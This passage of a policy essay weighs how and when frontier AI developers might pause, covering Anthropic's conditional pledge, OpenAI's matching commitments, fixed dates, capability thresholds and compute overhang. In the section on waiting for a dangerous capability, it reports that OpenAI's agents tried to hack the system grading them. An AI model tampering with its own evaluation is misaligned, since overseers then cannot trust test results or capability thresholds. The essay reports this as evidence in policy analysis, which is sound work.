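That is a fair description of what Anthropic gives up by making the pledge, but it leaves out what rivals could learn. In a stag hunt, each developer keeps going only because it doubts the others would pause, so hearing that one of them would join has some value. The pledge would be more useful with a date. If Anthropic had said that it would stop on 1 September provided four named companies agreed by 1 August, each of the four would have had to respond by then or be seen to refuse. Without a date, they could leave the offer unanswered without appearing to refuse it.

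OpenAI's proposals in November also lack dates. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on capability for AI developers. Eight days later Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that they named no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so nobody could tell when a developer had broken the commitment.

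### What rivals did after the announcements

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. This is the clearest case of one frontier developer copying another's safety announcement. Because Altman presented his pledge as a match, Amodei's announcement presumably affected at least the pledge's timing and wording.

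It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have admitted evaluators anyway. The attack on Hugging Face had put OpenAI under heavy political pressure, and METR had already investigated the attack and published a report in August. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord that recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If OpenAI knew the accord was coming, it had a reason to volunteer early.

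Matching a competitor's pledge is also easier than matching its practice. The blogger thezvi welcomed both commitments but judged that neither company had given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. The pledge is also about inspection, which takes away some of a developer's privacy but doesn't make it lose ground to competitors as stopping training would. OpenAI's response in September is therefore weak evidence of whether it would match a pause.

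Amodei suggests that good practice spreads through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. If he is right, a pause might influence rivals through hiring instead of through their training schedules. But he has an obvious interest in the theory, and candidates may mention whatever they think their new employer wants to hear.

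Google appears to have pressed ahead instead of slowing down. It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, after Anthropic had told investors about the delay and twelve days before the essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a reaction that contrasts Google's progress with Amodei's plea to slow down.

Neon can't have been a response to the essay, which didn't exist yet. It came out 23 days after the prospectus, which is far too little time to train a frontier model. Google could at most have responded to the prospectus by changing the release date of a model that was nearly ready.

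Google had also released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. At that rate of about one every eleven days, a release was very likely to fall in the 35 days between the prospectus and the essay. If Google did choose the day with Anthropic in mind, the start of trading in Anthropic's shares on 19 November was a better reason than the pretraining delay.

The release also does not show that Google ignored the delay, because a company can launch a finished model while changing its plans for the next one. Testing this would require comparing Google's training schedule and chip orders from before 26 October with those from December. For OpenAI, the equivalent evidence would be a draft of its evaluator policy from before 12 September.

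OpenAI could also have influenced Anthropic. OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic disclosed its own delay in October. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was giving up. A company loses less ground by pausing when its main competitor has just lost the same amount of time. But both companies were also reacting to the same alarming incidents that summer, which would have produced this sequence even if neither company had influenced the other.

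### Stopping at once

Lifland wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

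The rushing model gives one reason not to delay a pause until a future date. A developer that expects to stop in six months can borrow against future revenue, hire, and buy as many chips as it can. Those months may also be unusually productive. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six months of work now could yield what would recently have taken a year. Advance notice also gives companies time to lobby for a later date.

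An immediate pause would leave developers no time to react in advance, but nobody can carry one out literally. A large training run involves many thousands of chips and several teams, and somebody has to save the work, decide which smaller experiments the pause covers and tell customers what will happen. Asking developers to pause "as soon as possible" lets each one decide how soon that is. A developer that takes two months to stop might be stalling or might have a harder job, and its rivals won't know which.

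The failure of the 2023 letter is weak evidence that immediate pauses don't work, though it is sometimes taken as proof. The signatories had no power over the developers, and there was no way to confirm that anyone had stopped. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, so this objection is now much weaker.

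A single government can act without notice, as the United States did when it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. It could in principle stop the leading American developers overnight, though the courts might object. It couldn't do the same to Chinese developers, and negotiations with China would take months and give everyone warning. Pausing American development before the talks, as Lifland proposes, would prevent the talks from warning American developers, but the United States would give up the bargaining power of offering to stop.

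### A date a few weeks away

Supporters of starting a pause soon after it is announced accept that developers may rush to train more before it begins, but think the danger depends on the length of the notice. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for training and half to serve customers. When it hears of a coming pause, it moves a fifth of all its chips from customers to training, which raises its training capacity by 40 per cent. With two weeks' notice, it gains the equivalent of less than six extra days of training. With six months' notice, it gains about ten weeks, if customers put up with the slower service, and it may also have time to install new chips. Supporters consider six extra days of training acceptable for an orderly stop if the pause lasts six months.

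If developers announced a pause two weeks before it was due to start on 15 March, they could use that time to agree on which training runs to stop and to let inspectors in. A fixed date also makes bad faith easier to see than a promise to stop "soon", because any developer still training after that date has broken its word.

Most importantly, a date gives rivals something to agree to. One developer could say that it will stop on 15 March if two others publicly commit to the same day. That way no developer has to stop first, and one that wants to stop but fears being alone can find out whether others would join it.

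An agreed pause date works only for developers that would rather stop if the others did. A developer that would rather continue can accept the date, let the others stop, and then claim that a technical problem prevents it from stopping. To catch this, inspectors would have to be in place beforehand and able to report the same day. The other developers could also protect themselves by reserving the right to resume after a week if anyone failed to stop, but then a single developer could easily end the pause.

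Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product may be breaking the law, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A government could solve this by setting the date itself or exempting the agreement, but either takes months. A pause that starts two weeks after it is announced may therefore follow half a year of public debate, during which developers can see it coming and rush.

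### Waiting for a dangerous capability

Amodei prefers conditional halts to halts on fixed dates. He wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A halt on a fixed date may come too early or too late, since nobody knows what the models will be able to do by then. A conditional halt affects only the models that need to be stopped. It also gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, because better safeguards let them continue, whereas a fixed date stops them however careful they have been.

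Lifland expects bitter disputes over whether a given model is too risky, because the science of assessing risk is immature. He still thinks governments should have the power to block a model, but he would rather cap how much computing a developer may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and check what they are running much more easily than they can establish what a model might do.

Models may also interfere with the tests. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that was grading them. They seem to have done this to succeed at their task, not to hide an ability, but a threshold that depends on a test is unreliable if models can tamper with the test. A compute cap avoids that problem, but a developer that finds a more efficient method can make a more dangerous model within the same cap, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

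Who sets the threshold also matters. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules of this kind favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Amodei would apply them only at or near the frontier, which would spare most small companies but not those trying to catch up.

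The conditions for a pause can also be so strict that they are almost never met. In October *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would let a judge stop a model only if the Commerce Department requested it and there was an immediate danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer expecting that law would have much less reason to slow down than one expecting the powers Amodei described six weeks later.

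The 60 to 90 day waiting period starts when a developer finishes training a much better model, which is when the danger is supposed to increase, and everybody knows roughly how long it will last. The developer can't gain much by rushing to finish a model, because finishing starts the wait. But it has a reason to delay declaring the model finished, and to use an unfinished version for research in the meantime. A regulator could prevent this by counting from the day the model first reaches a certain score, but that brings back the problem of measurement.

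### Compute overhang and less careful rivals

Some people oppose any pause because of compute overhang, the computing power that builds up while training is halted and allows faster progress afterwards. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every six months, and its largest training run so far used 100 units of computing power. Without a pause, it would train a model with about 140 units after three months and one with 200 after six. If it stops training for six months while its chips keep arriving, its next model could use 200 units. Safety researchers would never study the 140-unit model, and a danger that might have appeared there in a mild form could first appear in the larger one.

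In this example, the 200-unit model still arrives when it would have without the pause, but some experience has been lost. The outcome would be worse if developers used the money they saved on training to buy even more chips. A pause might also have the opposite effect, because investors who expect a long halt have less reason to pay for data centres.

The overhang matters less if restrictions end gradually. Regulators could allow runs of 120 units in the first month after a pause and 140 in the third. Lifland's cap on research computing works similarly, since a developer could use its new chips to serve customers but not to build the next model. Some progress would continue even during a pause in training, because programmers would find better ways to use existing models and companies would build them into more of their work.

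The other objection to a pause is that only careful developers would stop. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months. A six-month American pause could therefore use up between half and all of that lead.

That arithmetic assumes Chinese developers would keep moving at the same speed without American models to follow. They have learned partly by training their models on the output of American ones, so they might slow down if American models stopped improving. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests when measured by China's ability to advance the frontier itself. The United States could also slow Chinese developers by tightening its controls on chips, as Amodei recommends. A unilateral pause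 would still shrink the American lead, but these points suggest that a short one would shrink it by less than the length of the pause.

The same argument applies between American companies. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by arguing, with rough numbers, that it shouldn't drop out alone if AI would go well 80 per cent of the time with Anthropic in front and 60 per cent of the time with somebody else in front. But if Anthropic has only a one-in-four chance of finishing first, staying in raises the overall chance of a good result from 60 to 65 per cent. If its presence also makes everyone else hurry, and that lowers the chance of a good result by more than five points whoever wins, Anthropic would do better to stop. Nobody has measured this effect, though Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field.

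Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how he would find out, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because a developer that objects only to stopping alone could accept a common date for a pause, while one that thinks the benefits of AI are worth the risk would refuse even if China had already agreed.

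Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the United States could gain a useful part of that time by giving up its own lead. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, in which case no American pause could last long enough unless China joined it, whenever it began.
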